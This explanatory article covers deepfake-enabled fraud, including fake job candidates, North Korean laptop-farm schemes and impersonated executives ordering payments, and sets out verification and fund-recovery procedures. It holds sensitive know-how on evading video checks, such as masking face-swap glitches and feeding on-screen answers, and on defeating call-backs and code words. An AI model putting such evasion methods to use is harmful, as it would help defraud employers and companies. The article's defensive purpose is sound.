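The police footage from May 2026 had the same lip-sync fault that the article treats as already fixed, so Heiding was probably right about at least some of the video criminals were using. Better tools have likely narrowed the gap since then, and the experiments lag behind those tools. But for someone approving a payment, the comparison matters less than it seems, because flawed video still helped criminals take S$4.9 million.

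Blurred edges or lips that don't match the speech are reason enough to stop the call and contact the person another way, even though the cause will often be a bad connection. Visual faults helped make Jason Rebholz, Evoke's chief executive, suspicious of a fake job candidate.

The absence of faults is much weaker evidence. Suppose an employee thinks a request for money has a 10% chance of being fraudulent. If the employee judged as accurately as the viewers in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, deciding that the caller looks real would reduce that chance only to about 4%. This is still far too high for a payment of half a million dollars, and an employee busy following the meeting would probably judge less accurately than those viewers.

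Victor Keong, a lecturer quoted in the Singapore University of Technology and Design's *Police release deepfake video footage and teach public the “3A Method”*, says that lips, blinking and lighting are hard to judge during a high-pressure live call, and recommends assessing the whole situation instead. The finance director in Singapore could have done this, however convincing the chief executive's face was, by asking why the CFO had used WhatsApp and why a restructuring required him to pay an unfamiliar company.

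## The fake job candidate interviewed by Evoke's chief executive

Jason Rebholz had reasons to doubt his job candidate before he saw the candidate's face. Rebholz runs Evoke Security, a small start-up that works on securing AI systems. He had spent more than a decade responding to cyberattacks and four years as head of information security at an insurer, according to a biography from Pivot Point Security (2026). In January 2026 he advertised vacancies on LinkedIn, and a stranger messaged him to recommend someone for a security researcher's job.

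IT Brew's *An AI security company's tango with a deepfake applicant* gives Rebholz's fullest account. The stranger's profile picture was a cartoon character. He said the candidate lived overseas, but the résumé put the candidate's latest job in San Francisco. He had also marked himself as open to work but wasn't applying for the job himself. Each oddity had an innocent explanation. For example, many security professionals keep their faces off the internet, and the stranger said he had just found another job.

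The résumé looked good. It was hosted on Vercel, a platform for building web apps, which made Rebholz suspect that an AI coding tool had produced it. But he told The Register that a developer might well do that, in an interview quoted in *Deepfakes Are Entering the Talent Pool, Putting Customer Trust at Risk* (Willing, 2026).

The stranger then introduced the candidate, "Kenta", by email. The Guardian reported that emails went to Rebholz's spam folder. But the stranger made sure Rebholz had seen the introduction, told him when Kenta replied and pressed him to respond right away. Rebholz, who often gets referrals, told IT Brew that nobody had ever pressured him like this.

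Kenta joined the Google Meet call with his camera off. Rebholz told IT Brew that it took 30 to 45 seconds to come on, while The Guardian reported nearly a minute. Rebholz says he guessed during the wait that he was about to see a deepfake. When the video appeared, the background was fake and the face looked soft around the edges. CybersecAsia's *Deepfake job applicant nearly fools AI‑security CEO in hiring interview* (2026) adds that Kenta's glasses reflected a green screen and his dimples kept appearing and disappearing.

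Kenta took control of the conversation and asked about the role. When Rebholz asked him to go over his career, he laughed. He repeated questions before answering them, and his answers echoed Rebholz's public statements, according to CybersecAsia. ThaiCERT's *AI Security Startup CEO Shares Near-Miss With Deepfake Job Applicant* (2026) suggests that an AI program may have been writing his answers, though anyone who had read Rebholz's posts could have given similar answers.

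Rebholz finished the interview and sent the part he had recorded to Moveris, a company that sells deepfake detection. Moveris put the chance of a face swap at 95%, and Rebholz rejected the candidate. The score is weaker evidence than the "confirmation" several reports call it, because commercial detectors have done badly on videos from social media, but there were also half a dozen other warning signs.

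### Why he carried on

Rebholz also said he was 95% certain during the call that the candidate was fake. He kept going because he worried about costing a real person a job, and Willing quotes him as asking himself, "what if I'm wrong". He also had to overcome the awkwardness of asking a stranger whether his face was real.

Some retellings exaggerate how close the deception came to succeeding. CybersecAsia says Rebholz nearly hired the candidate, and ThaiCERT says he almost fell victim. But he told The Register he had known it was a deepfake "the whole time", and neither retelling describes any step towards a job offer.

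Continuing the interview was also fairly safe. It didn't commit the company to anything, so Rebholz could wait for the analysis before deciding. The finance director in Singapore no longer had that option once he had sent the money. The main danger was that Rebholz might reveal something confidential while answering Kenta's questions.

Reports also differ on where Rebholz works. Willing calls him an adviser at Expel, another security company, and doesn't mention Evoke. Rebholz told Pivot Point Security that he holds both positions, but the vacancy was at Evoke.

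### What the candidate may have wanted

Nobody has reported a loss, and the applicant's identity and aim are unknown. If hired, the applicant could have collected a salary, used the company's systems and copied its trade secrets.

The applicant's link to North Korea is only a suspicion. CybersecAsia says Rebholz "later learned" that the applicant probably belonged to a network linked to North Korea, while ThaiCERT says only that the scam is believed to have such a link. Both were retelling The Register's article, and neither gives evidence. Dominic Forrest, technology chief of the identity-verification company iProov, told IT Brew that the scam sounded like "a low-effort attempt" rather than the work of North Koreans, but he was also judging from a description.

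The suspicion is understandable because North Korea has placed remote IT workers in Western companies for years. The workers apply under stolen or purchased identities, often American ones. An accomplice in the United States receives the company's laptop, keeps it running at home and installs remote-access software, so the worker seems to be in the country. Prosecutors call such a home a "laptop farm". One American accomplice, Christina Chapman, also filled out identity forms for the workers and charged them US$176,850 for her help, according to Fortune (2025).

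The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes the largest of the three cases in the table. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang helped workers who used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans, and received prison sentences of 108 and 92 months in April 2026. The figures for Erick Prince's group come from CyberScoop, and those for Michael Bostelle and Juan Pena come from *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026). Prosecutors charged Bostelle and Pena in a case announced in October 2026, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

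| Case | US companies | Money obtained | Average per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Wang | more than 100 | more than US$5 million | about US$50,000 |
| Bostelle and Pena (alleged) | about 70 | more than US$3 million | about US$43,000 |
| Prince and alleged co-conspirators | 64 | nearly US$950,000 | about US$15,000 |

The Justice Department announced the Bostelle and Pena charges together with searches of more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas, where agents seized about 187 devices. In another case, Oleksandr Didenko was sentenced to 60 months for selling stolen identities that North Koreans used to get jobs at 40 companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*. In a December 2024 indictment, prosecutors accused 14 North Koreans of taking at least US$88 million from businesses over six years.

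The averages are small for a fraud against a company, and the employer usually got some work in return. But a company can lose far more through the access it gives the worker. *Beating 261 competitors* (Sievers, 2026) describes a remote IT worker who secretly downloaded company data for four months. After the company dismissed him, it received emails that included some of the stolen data and demanded a six-figure sum in cryptocurrency.

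None of these totals is a count of deepfakes, and the schemes can work without deepfakes. A stolen identity can pass a background check because it belongs to a real person with a history. A face swap could help the applicant if the employer also compares their face with that person's photograph.

### Jake Moore's invented candidates

In an experiment he described in 2026, Jake Moore tested whether an invented person could get a job. Moore advises the security company ESET and used to work on cybercrime for the British police. For his first candidate, Jack Morris, he laid an AI-generated face over his own but kept his own voice. Jack had a CV written by ChatGPT, a LinkedIn profile and a forged passport. After two interviews, an IT firm offered Jack a sales job at £38,000 a year.

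A colleague was unimpressed and told Moore to try it as a woman. To become Jackie Morris, a woman he invented, Moore had to change his voice, hair and build as well as his face. He gave her an Instagram account with photos of a beach walk with her dog and her husband, Jack. According to HRD's *She beat 261 applicants for the job. She wasn't real*, Jackie won a £30,000 marketing job that 262 people had applied for.

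To hide faults that might have exposed him, Moore lowered the camera's resolution, blurred the background and kept his hands out of the picture. If the software failed, he could press a button to play a blurred clip of himself asking whether anyone could hear him, and then cut the connection. Another program listened to the interviewer and showed him suggested answers.

HRD reports that the voice software cost US$50 and the face-swapping tool was free, though Sievers adds that Moore needed a powerful graphics card. HRD says he created Jack in hours, but Sievers says the preparation took four months. Jackie took another four months, or five according to Moore's interview with Cluley in *Meta sees everything, Copy Fail, and a deepfake gets hired*. That is a lot of work for one job, but a criminal could send the same candidate to hundreds of employers.

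The company interviewed only four people, including Jackie. It ruled out the other 258 applicants on their written applications, before the fake face or voice played any part, so her win over 261 rivals is weaker evidence about deepfakes than it seems.

The two job offers also don't give a success rate, because none of the accounts gives the number of employers who turned Jackie down. Moore told Cluley only that he had "tried everywhere" as Jackie and got a few interviews. The first firm's chief executive had agreed to the experiment, but the interviewers didn't know about it. Moore declined both jobs, so neither identity was tested on the job. He also has an interest in the subject, since ESET sells security products and sponsored the podcast episode in which Cluley interviewed him.

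### Checks from first contact to first login

A company can first check the person who introduced the candidate, which is where Rebholz's doubts began. If the referrer claims to have worked with the candidate, the company can call their former employer on a published number and ask whether both worked there. This catches an invented work history, but not a candidate using a real person's identity, because that person did hold the job. Shared LinkedIn contacts are weak evidence. Forrest says impostors pose as iProov employees and connect with iProov's new staff to look credible.

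Honest applicants may not want their current employer to know they are leaving, so the company should ask before calling and leave that employer until last. It also shouldn't reject someone just for having little online presence, since some people stay off social media for privacy or safety.

Indeed suggests a phone screening before the video interview, so that the interviewer can compare the two conversations. A mismatch may reveal that the candidate has forgotten an invented work history or that someone else is doing the interview, since some job seekers hire professionals to interview for them. Someone using a program like Moore's could stay consistent across both conversations. Deaf applicants and people with speech impairments may need to do the phone screening in writing, and nervous people also contradict themselves, so a mismatch is a reason to ask another question rather than reject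 the candidate.

SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, lists conditions for video interviews from an adviser named Hill. Candidates must keep the camera on, turn off backgrounds and filters, remove headphones, hold photo ID beside their face and agree to a recording. Without a virtual background, blurred edges around the head are harder to explain away, and a recording lets someone check the picture later, as Rebholz did. Hill accepts that a skilled faker could still get through. Moore's forged passports were meant for this kind of ID check, and removing headphones would not have stopped his prompts, which appeared on a screen.

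These conditions also burden honest candidates. A candidate may have to show a bedroom or a shared home. Someone with a hearing impairment may need headphones to follow the conversation. An ID card reveals a date of birth and perhaps a nationality before the company has decided whether to hire, and identity thieves can use a stored image of it. The company can reduce the harm by asking only finalists for ID, looking at the card without keeping a copy, and deleting recordings after the decision.

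Asking candidates to pass a hand in front of their face works less well than it used to. In one 2025 case, the candidate refused (Fortune, 2025), and in another, described in a separate Fortune (2025) article, the candidate left the call at once. Moore told Cluley that his software had failed this test a year earlier. By 2026 it froze on an earlier image when a hand came near, which looked like a bad connection. Rebholz suggests asking the candidate to handle an object in the room, but similar software may pass that test too.

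Some disabled applicants can't make the gesture, and a facial difference or an unusual way of speaking can look like a deepfake glitch. Cluley raised a similar worry about people with unfamiliar accents, poor lighting or cheap webcams. Moore replied that he would go and meet them. This is a good rule for every check on a video call, because a suspicion then leads to verifying the person's identity instead of rejecting them.

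Background checks catch false qualifications and people with no history, but they can completely miss a stolen identity. Sievers describes a company that checked a candidate's CV, background and references, interviewed him and still hired an impostor. These checks also hurt honest people when a record is out of date or belongs to someone with the same name, so applicants should see what the search found and have a chance to correct it.

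Meeting a candidate in person defeats a face swap. If the candidate is too far away, Moore suggests paying a firm in their country to meet them and check their documents. In a survey of recruitment executives reported by Willing, 54% had interviewed people they suspected of using AI to help with answers, but only 17% had increased in-person interviews because of concerns about AI fraud.

An accomplice could still attend the meeting while someone else does the work, so the company should check that the person it met is the one who joins calls after the start date. Travel is hard for some disabled people and for those who care for relatives, so the employer should ask only the finalist to travel, pay for the trip and offer to meet near the candidate's home. ThaiCERT's summary includes a stricter suggestion, a first week on site, which would rule out many of the people who need remote work most.

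Delivering the laptop gives the company its next chance to catch an impostor. Handing it over in person, after matching the new employee to the ID already checked, makes a laptop farm harder to run. A request to send it to a different address is worth a call, though the employee may have moved or be staying with family. Blocking unapproved remote-access software stops the method Chapman used, but a worker could still control the laptop with external hardware. The company should also make sure the block doesn't affect software that a disabled employee relies on.

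Finally, a company can limit new employees' access. In Sievers's account, the impostor who passed every check began loading malware as soon as he received his laptop, but did little damage because the company restricts what new employees can access and noticed within minutes. These limits slow honest newcomers down a little, but they apply to everyone and don't require anyone to judge a face. They work less well if access widens automatically after a few months, because a patient impostor can do the job until then.

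## Checking an instruction to pay before sending money

A check on a payment, like a limit on what a new employee can access, should work even if nobody notices anything wrong with a face or voice. The employee needs to confirm the instruction through a channel that the person asking for the money did not supply. In order, the steps are:

1. Recognise a request that needs checking.
2. End the contact.
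3. Make a call-back check, by contacting the supposed sender on a number or channel the company already held.
4. Confirm any outside lawyer through the law firm's published number.
5. Get a second approval from someone the requester did not choose.
6. Verify the new account.
7. Delay the release of the money.

### Deciding which requests to check

A company can rely on employees to spot suspicious requests, or it can set fixed rules. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Fraudsters allegedly used AI to impersonate CEOs* advises employees to be wary of anyone who wants a deal handled quickly and quietly, and suggests asking whether it is unusual for senior managers to contact them. But in the Singapore fraud, neither the secrecy nor the message from the CFO would have looked unusual. A fixed rule applies even when nobody is suspicious, and an employee who follows it doesn't have to tell the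 boss that he sounded fake.

The simplest rule is to check every payment above a certain amount, but fraudsters who know or guess the limit can ask for slightly less or split the payment. A rule that covers every new account and every change of account details is harder to get around, because the money has to reach an account the criminals control. They would have to get that account approved in advance, perhaps by posing as a new supplier with a small bill or an old supplier that has changed banks. The company should therefore check an account when someone adds or changes it, as well as before any large payment. It can also check any instruction that arrives outside its usual payment system, for example on WhatsApp.

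### Ending the contact and calling back

The employee should leave the call or chat before checking the instruction, because a fraudster who is still on the line can answer objections, offer a number to ring or bring in a "colleague". If company rules require a call-back, it is better to say so, since a real executive will know the rule. Blaming a bad connection may suit someone who is afraid of offending the boss. The fraudster may ring again a minute later, so an incoming call should never count as a call-back check, whatever name appears on the screen.

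Speaking to the executive in person is the strongest check. Calling the mobile number in the company's own records is nearly as good and works when the executive is abroad. An assistant can help find an executive who doesn't answer, but may know nothing about the payment. Company chat is the weakest choice because a criminal may have hijacked an account or created a convincing fake. The CFO of the Singapore healthcare firm, for instance, was dealing with impostors in a Microsoft Teams chat.

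Fraudsters can also tamper with the executive's phone number. They might email the personnel department weeks earlier about the chief executive's "new phone", or persuade a phone company to move the real number to their own SIM card. Changes to executives' numbers therefore need the same care as changes to bank accounts. More simply, fraudsters can make the request while the executive is on a long flight. If nobody can reach the executive, the payment has to wait.

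The call must also go to the person who supposedly gave the original order. In the US$36.3 million fraud of April 2026, the CFO took instructions from the real chief executive, who would have confirmed them in good faith. The call needed to go to the chairman, whom the scammer was impersonating.

### Lawyers and secrecy agreements

To check an outside lawyer, the employee should look up the law firm in the legal regulator's register, ring its main number and ask for the lawyer by name. The register is safer than the firm's website, because fraudsters can build a website for an invented firm and answer its phone. They can also use the name of a real partner at a real firm, as US prosecutors allege in a case announced in November 2026, so finding the lawyer's profile online proves very little. A real firm may refuse to discuss a client's business, in which case the company's legal department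 can confirm whether it hired the firm. The employee still needs to call the executive, because the same impostor may have fooled a genuine lawyer.

A secrecy agreement is never a reason for an employee to skip these calls. A real agreement keeps a deal from outsiders and from colleagues who don't need to know. The executive who supposedly ordered the payment already knows about the deal, so asking that executive reveals nothing, and a ban on asking would mainly protect an impostor.

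A second approver might not know about a confidential deal, so the company can name two or three people in advance, such as the treasurer and the head of legal, who are allowed to check any payment, however confidential. They need to know the amount, the recipient and who gave the order, but often not the reason for the deal. Listed companies commonly keep a list of people who know about an unannounced deal, and they can add the checker to it.

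The company has to settle this beforehand because fraudsters prepare answers to employees' questions. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a handwritten script called "Lawyer Call", which one of the accused allegedly used to persuade victims not to talk to fellow employees. According to Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, if an employee asked whether anyone else had signed the secrecy agreement, the scripted answer was that the boss had expected the question and nobody else had signed yet. After that, asking a colleague could feel like going behind the boss's back. A written rule from the chief executive that no agreement overrides the payment checks would let the employee reply without accusing anyone.

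### The second approver

The requester should have no say in who gives the second approval, since a fraudster could suggest someone they have already deceived. The company can assign the job to a fixed person, such as the treasurer, or rotate it. A fixed approver learns what normal payments look like, but a fraudster can identify that person on LinkedIn and prepare a story for both the approver and the employee sending the money. A rota is less predictable but requires more trained people. The company can also have its bank refuse to release money until two people have logged in, which makes the step hard to skip under pressure. A small firm with only one finance employee could use a director or its outside accountant as the second approver.

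None of this helps if the second person approves the payment because the first one vouches for it. The approver should make a separate call-back, or at least ask whom the first employee reached and on what number.

In October 2024, an employee at a New York investment bank received an email that appeared to come from the chief executive, with a secrecy agreement attached and the name of a lawyer to call. According to Brinsa's account of the indictment, the group sought about US$2.85 million. The employee authorised a wire transfer, but the bank's back office stopped it. The healthcare firm's requirement for a physical signature had a similar effect, because in both cases a deceived employee's agreement was not enough to send the money.

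### The new account and the delay

Some banks check whether the recipient's name matches the name on the account. This check is quick and catches a mule account that belongs to someone else, but it doesn't catch a shell company paid under its own name. Regulation Asia reported that Singapore's inter-bank transfers had no built-in check of this kind in June 2025, and that the Monetary Authority of Singapore was considering stronger safeguards.

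If a known supplier has supposedly changed banks, the employee can call the supplier on a number from an old contract. For an unfamiliar company, the public company register may show when it was formed and who its directors are. A toy importer formed a month ago would be an unusual recipient for restructuring money, although real restructurings do create new companies. A test payment of one dollar is almost useless because the fraudster will confirm that it arrived. These checks can give the company a reason to refuse a payment, but an account that passes them all may still belong to a criminal.

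Finally, the company can hold the money for a fixed period, such as one working day, or until someone has recorded every check as complete. A fixed period is easy to enforce and gives people time to think, but it can pass without anyone checking anything. Waiting for the checks is safer, though a busy employee may record them as complete without making the calls. The two methods work well together. Holding payments can upset suppliers and cause trouble when a real deal has a deadline, so the company needs a way to do the checks faster in an emergency without skipping any.

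Patient fraudsters can plan around a delay. In the US$36.3 million case, the first transfer came four days after the fake chairman's first call, so a one-day hold would have helped only if someone had used it to call the real chairman. Singapore's banks also have safeguards that can delay a transfer. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Launch of Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* lists exemptions for some routine transactions, such as recurring standing instructions. A company should ask its bank whether the safeguards cover its accounts before relying on them.

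### The Singapore fraud under this procedure

The table applies the seven steps to the finance director's payment of 26 March 2025, using the facts published by the Singapore Police Force.

| Step | Relevant facts | Would it have stopped the payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the request | The money went to a mule account, which the company had probably never paid before | Not by itself, but a rule on new accounts would have triggered the other checks |
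| End the contact | The director paid the day after the Zoom call | No, because he had already left the call |
| Call-back check | The scammers were impersonating the CFO and the chief executive | Yes, if he had reached either of them on a known number |
| Confirm the lawyer | Police do not name the law firm or say whether it exists | Probably, whether the scammers had invented the firm or borrowed its name |
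| Second approval | Police do not say whether anyone else approved the payment | Unknown; yes if the approver had contacted the real CFO |
| Verify the account | It was a company account in Singapore; the holder's name is not public | Unknown; the name may have matched the instruction |
| Delay release | The scammer asked for another US$1.4 million the next day | Unknown; it would have depended on what he did with the time |

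A one-day delay might not have saved the money. The director became suspicious only after the second demand, which the scammer probably made because the first payment had arrived. If the company had held that payment, the director might have received another reassuring call from the lawyer instead.

### Ferrari and WPP in 2024

A Ferrari executive stopped a similar fraud in July 2024 by asking a question. The attempt began with WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, according to *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (Lepido, 2024). They came from an unfamiliar number, with a photo of Vigna in front of the company's prancing-horse logo. The sender mentioned a big acquisition, told the executive to expect a secrecy agreement from a lawyer, and said that Italy's market regulator and the Milan stock exchange already knew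 about the deal.

A phone call followed, in which the caller convincingly imitated Vigna's voice and southern Italian accent. He said he was using a different phone because the matter was confidential, and that the deal required a currency hedge, a transaction that protects against changes in exchange rates. The executive became suspicious and then noticed slight mechanical tones in the voice. "Sorry, Benedetto, but I need to identify you," the executive said, and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The call ended abruptly.

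Lepido cites unnamed people familiar with the episode, and Ferrari declined to comment. If the sources' account is right, the question confirmed a doubt the executive already had. Someone who believed the story might not have asked it.

The attempt on the advertising group WPP, which came to light in May 2024, also used video. According to TechInformed, which drew on a Guardian report, scammers used a public photo of the chief executive, Mark Read, to set up a WhatsApp account and arrange a Microsoft Teams meeting with another senior executive. They played a clone of Read's voice alongside YouTube footage of him and posed as him in the meeting's chat window. They tried to get money and personal details by asking the head of one of WPP's agencies to set up a new business.

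The question or doubt that ended the WPP attempt is not public. A spokesperson credited the "vigilance" of WPP's people, including the executive concerned. In an email to the company's leadership, Read listed warning signs such as requests for passports and talk of a secret acquisition. He meant the list as advice to staff, and the target may have noticed something else.

### Passwords and personal questions

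The Ferrari question worked well because the answer was recent and private. A question about Vigna's career or birthplace would have been much weaker, since a fraudster could look up the answer during the call. Criminals may also find a private answer in an email account they have broken into. Real executives also forget things, and one who recommends a lot of books could easily give the wrong answer. A wrong answer is therefore a reason to hang up and call back. Calling back takes only a few more minutes, so it is worth doing before paying even when the answer is right.

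With a shared code word, an employee doesn't have to think of a good question under pressure. Levin's *Three Deepfake Threats Financial Institutions Can't Ignore from Singapore's MAS* reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore suggests code words and one-time passwords for sensitive business processes that rely on voice or video to identify people. A code word costs little, but it leaks easily. Someone may type it into a chat, say it in a meeting that software is transcribing, or remember it after leaving the company. An employee who says the word first may be giving it to a fraudster, who can then use it on a colleague. The executive should therefore say it first, and the company should change it after each use.

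People also forget code words they rarely use, so they write them down or let each other skip the check. A one-time code from an app doesn't have to be remembered, and a stolen one stops working within a minute. But a fraudster can phone the real executive, pretend to be from the IT department, ask for the current code and immediately give it to the employee. It is unclear how often any of this happens in companies. Both methods help an employee decide quickly whether to continue a conversation, but neither is secure enough to authorize a payment of half a million dollars.

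### What the checks cost

Suppose a company makes 2,000 payments a year and spends 10 minutes checking each one, using staff who cost US$60 an hour. The checks would take about 333 hours and cost US$20,000 a year, which is 4% of the US$499,000 that the finance director sent. If the checks stopped every such fraud, they would break even at a company that otherwise had a 4% chance each year of losing US$499,000, or about one loss every 25 years.

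If only 100 of the payments go to new accounts and the company checks only those, the cost falls to US$1,000, or 0.2% of the possible loss. The table also shows how likely a loss would have to be if the checks stopped only half of the frauds.

| Payments checked | Yearly cost | Break-even yearly chance of loss, if checks stop all frauds | If they stop half |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | US$20,000 | 4% | 8% |
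| 100 to new accounts | US$1,000 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

A company can't know its own chance of being defrauded, but it would have to think that chance was very low to skip a check that covers its cost if it prevents one loss in 500 years. Checking the other 1,900 payments is harder to justify, because it costs US$19,000 and would mostly catch frauds that use an account the company has already approved.

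The example leaves out several costs, including training, the time of the executive who answers the phone and of the second approver, and any harm from paying late. It also assumes that the company would lose the full amount sent, although banks and police sometimes recover part or all of it.

Other omissions make the checks look less valuable than they are. A fraud can be far larger than US$499,000, and a deceived employee may pay more than once. The company also has to pay for an investigation and perhaps for lawyers. The checks can also catch ordinary mistakes and fake invoices. A small firm that could not survive the loss should be willing to spend more than this kind of average would justify.

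### What the authorities advise, and the evidence for it

Singapore's police published advice for businesses on 12 March 2025 and again on 7 April, with their account of the finance director's case. Both times, they advised companies to set up a way of verifying calls and messages from senior executives, and to confirm sudden or urgent transfer requests directly with the relevant people through "established communication channels", which amounts to a call-back check. Neither list of advice includes a second approver, a delay or a call to the law firm, although the police describe the fake lawyers in the March advisory.

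The April list drops the March advice to examine the picture and sound. Police may have cut it only to shorten the list, since they were still pointing out visual faults in May 2026.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore's September 2025 paper is aimed at financial institutions and recommends more safeguards. Crowe's *Deepfakes and the Changing Risk Landscape for Finance Institutions* (2025) summarises its measures against impersonation. Staff should verify requests through separate, trusted channels, and high-risk transactions should require extra verification and separation of duties, so that no single person can both order and approve a payment. The paper also suggests detection software on company devices, which has the weaknesses already described, and multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. This can keep a thief out of the payment system, but it would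 not have stopped the finance director in Singapore, who was presumably entitled to use it.

The Ministry of Law's *Cyber Risks Associated with Generative Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* (2025) passes on the central bank's advice to Singapore's regulated dealers in precious stones and metals. It mainly covers checking customers' identities, and its measures include verification by documents, phone or video. Video would be a poor way to confirm a payment order unless the employee started the call using contact details the company already held. Because the ministry was summarising the central bank's paper, its document is not independent support for the advice.

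The police lists and the ministry's letter give no figures on how much these checks reduce losses, and evidence from fraud cases is limited. A call-back check would have exposed the fake CFO in Singapore, and later controls stopped payments at the New York bank and the healthcare firm. These cases show that the checks can work, but not how often they do. Reports of successful frauds rarely state which checks the company had or whether employees followed them.

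A company can collect some evidence of its own through the simulation exercises the central bank recommends. It could send its finance staff a fake order from the chief executive, involving a lawyer and a secrecy agreement, and count how many call back on a known number before approving the payment. This would show whether people use the checks when the boss seems to be in a hurry, but not how much money the checks save.

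## Recovering money after it has been sent

The finance director in Singapore alerted HSBC on 27 March 2025, the day after he paid. HSBC immediately told the Anti-Scam Centre, the part of the Singapore Police Force that traces and freezes stolen money. The centre traced the money and asked its counterpart in the Hong Kong police, the Anti-Deception Coordination Centre, for help. On 28 March the Hong Kong centre withheld everything that had reached accounts there, just over US$494,000. Singapore police seized the remaining sum of just over US$5,000, which was still in the mule account.

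The two sums add up to the amount sent, just over US$499,000, so the criminals don't seem to have kept any of it. The Guardian's article reported the payment but not this outcome, so its readers would reasonably have assumed that the company lost the money.

### Withheld is not returned

In Singapore's police statistics, "recovered" money is money that police have frozen in the accounts of scammers or mules, and the figure does not refer to money returned to victims, according to a footnote in the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). The police headline saying that the two forces had recovered the money therefore may not mean that the company got it back. Lee's report was otherwise accurate, but its headline said that the director "nearly loses" the money, which assumes that the company would get it back.

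There seems to be no public report that the company got its money back, so its net loss could be anything from zero to about US$499,000, plus whatever it spent on lawyers.

The US$5,000 in Singapore can be returned only by court order. Once an investigation ends, the investigating officer asks a judge to order the money returned to whoever is entitled to it, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Average Duration* (2022). This takes longer if several victims claim the same money or prosecutors need it for a trial. If police can't find the owner, they publish a notice and wait six months for claims before the state takes the money, according to the Ministry's *Percentage of Financial Crime Cases Involving Confiscated Assets* (2025).

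The much larger sum in Hong Kong is harder to get back. Police there investigate the fraud but don't decide who owns the frozen money, according to an article on Mondaq. Unless the banks agree to return it, the victim usually has to sue the account holder. After winning, the victim can ask for a garnishee order, which makes the bank pay them from the fraudster's account. Lawyers once favoured a faster route, called a vesting order, but Hong Kong judges disagree about whether it is available, according to the law firm Hill Dickinson. The finance director's company would also need bank records to show that the money in Hong Kong was its own, because it had paid an account in Singapore.

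Recovery can take more than a year, as a smaller case shows. A caller defrauded Roberta Teh, a Singaporean, in April 2021, and her money turned up in a Hong Kong bank account. A Hong Kong judge ordered its return about 18 months later, according to The Star's *HK Court orders return of S$99,500 to Singaporean scam victim* (2022).

### How recalls and freezes work

In a recall, the bank that sent the money asks the receiving bank to return it. This can work if the receiving bank hasn't yet credited the account, but is very unlikely to work afterwards, according to the Mondaq article. By then, the receiving bank would be taking money from its own customer based only on another bank's claim.

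The sending bank can make it easier for the receiving bank to return the money by offering an indemnity, a promise to cover the receiving bank's losses if the account holder turns out to have a right to the money. Some Hong Kong banks will return money on those terms, though most want a court order first, according to Conventus Law (2020).

A freeze keeps the money where it is until someone decides who owns it. In Hong Kong, a bank that learns of a fraud reports it to the Joint Financial Intelligence Unit, which police and customs officers run together. The head of the unit can then send the bank a "letter of no consent", as the law firm Tanner De Witt's *A relief to victims of fraud* describes. The letter tells the bank that the police do not consent to its handling the money. It is not a court order, but a bank that pays out anyway risks committing a money-laundering offence, so the bank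 freezes the account itself. The city's highest court upheld this system in April 2024, in a decision that the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) summarises. Police have not said whether they used such a letter for the finance director's money.

Acting within hours matters because a bank can freeze only the money still in the account. Lewis Silkin's lawyers found that criminals very often spread stolen money over several accounts within a day. Police then have to trace each transfer and ask another bank for help, perhaps in another country, while the criminals can move the money again with just a phone. Police can lose the trail when the money is withdrawn as cash, and cryptocurrency is hard to trace.

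The finance director's company was lucky because its money had moved only once more and was still in Hong Kong two days after he paid. The table compares his case with two from April 2026 that the Singapore Police Force described. One is the fake-chairman fraud, and in the other, an employee of a commodity trading firm paid a fake supplier whose email address had two letters swapped.

| Fraud | First payment to discovery | Amount sent | Police secured |
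|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director, 2025 | 1 day | US$499,000 | all |
| Commodity trading firm, 2026 | 1 day | US$6.6 million | all |
| Fake chairman, 2026 | 4 days | US$36.3 million | about US$20.8 million (57%) |

In the fake-chairman case, US$9.7 million was still in Singapore when police stepped in, but about US$26.5 million had gone to Hong Kong. Police there found US$11.1 million of it in bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. The pattern fits the advice to report quickly, but three cases are weak evidence, and police publicized all three as successes.

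### FRONTIER+

Singapore's request to Hong Kong went through FRONTIER+, a network that lets national anti-scam centres contact each other directly. The Singapore Police Force's *Operation FRONTIER+* (2025) gives the full name as "Funds Recovery Operations & Networks Team, Inspiring Effective Resolution Plus". The centres share intelligence in real time, trace money for each other and run joint operations.

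The network began in October 2024 with seven members: Singapore, Hong Kong, Malaysia, Thailand, the Maldives, South Korea and Australia. By mid-2026 it had 14, after adding Macao, Canada, Indonesia, Brunei, South Africa, Dubai and the United States. Neither the United Kingdom nor any European Union country is a member.

Members of the network can sometimes help when money has gone to a country outside it. The commodity trading firm's US$6.6 million went to Oman, which isn't a member, so Singapore's police asked Dubai's police to put them in touch with the Omani authorities.

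Aileen Yap, an assistant director at Singapore's Anti-Scam Command, has said that the network is faster than conventional channels. That is plausible, since a formal request for legal assistance can pass through several government departments. But police have not published response times from before and after October 2024, and they still fail to seize most of the money. During a two-month operation in 2026, ten members investigated scams that had cost victims about US$752 million and seized US$161 million, or 21%.

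### How much money police freeze

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center has a team that asks banks to freeze stolen transfers. In 2025 it froze US$679 million (58%) of the US$1.16 billion at stake in 3,900 cases, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). The international rate in the table comes from subtracting the figures for transfers within the United States, given in the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, from these totals. The full-year figures for Singapore come from the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*.

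| Cases counted | Amount lost | Frozen | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI requests, domestic, 2025 | US$833 million | US$507 million | 61% |
| FBI requests, international, 2025 | US$331 million | US$172 million | 52% |
| All reported scams, Singapore, 2025 | S$913 million | S$141 million | 15% |
| All reported scams, Singapore, first half of 2026 | S$411 million | S$98 million | 24% |

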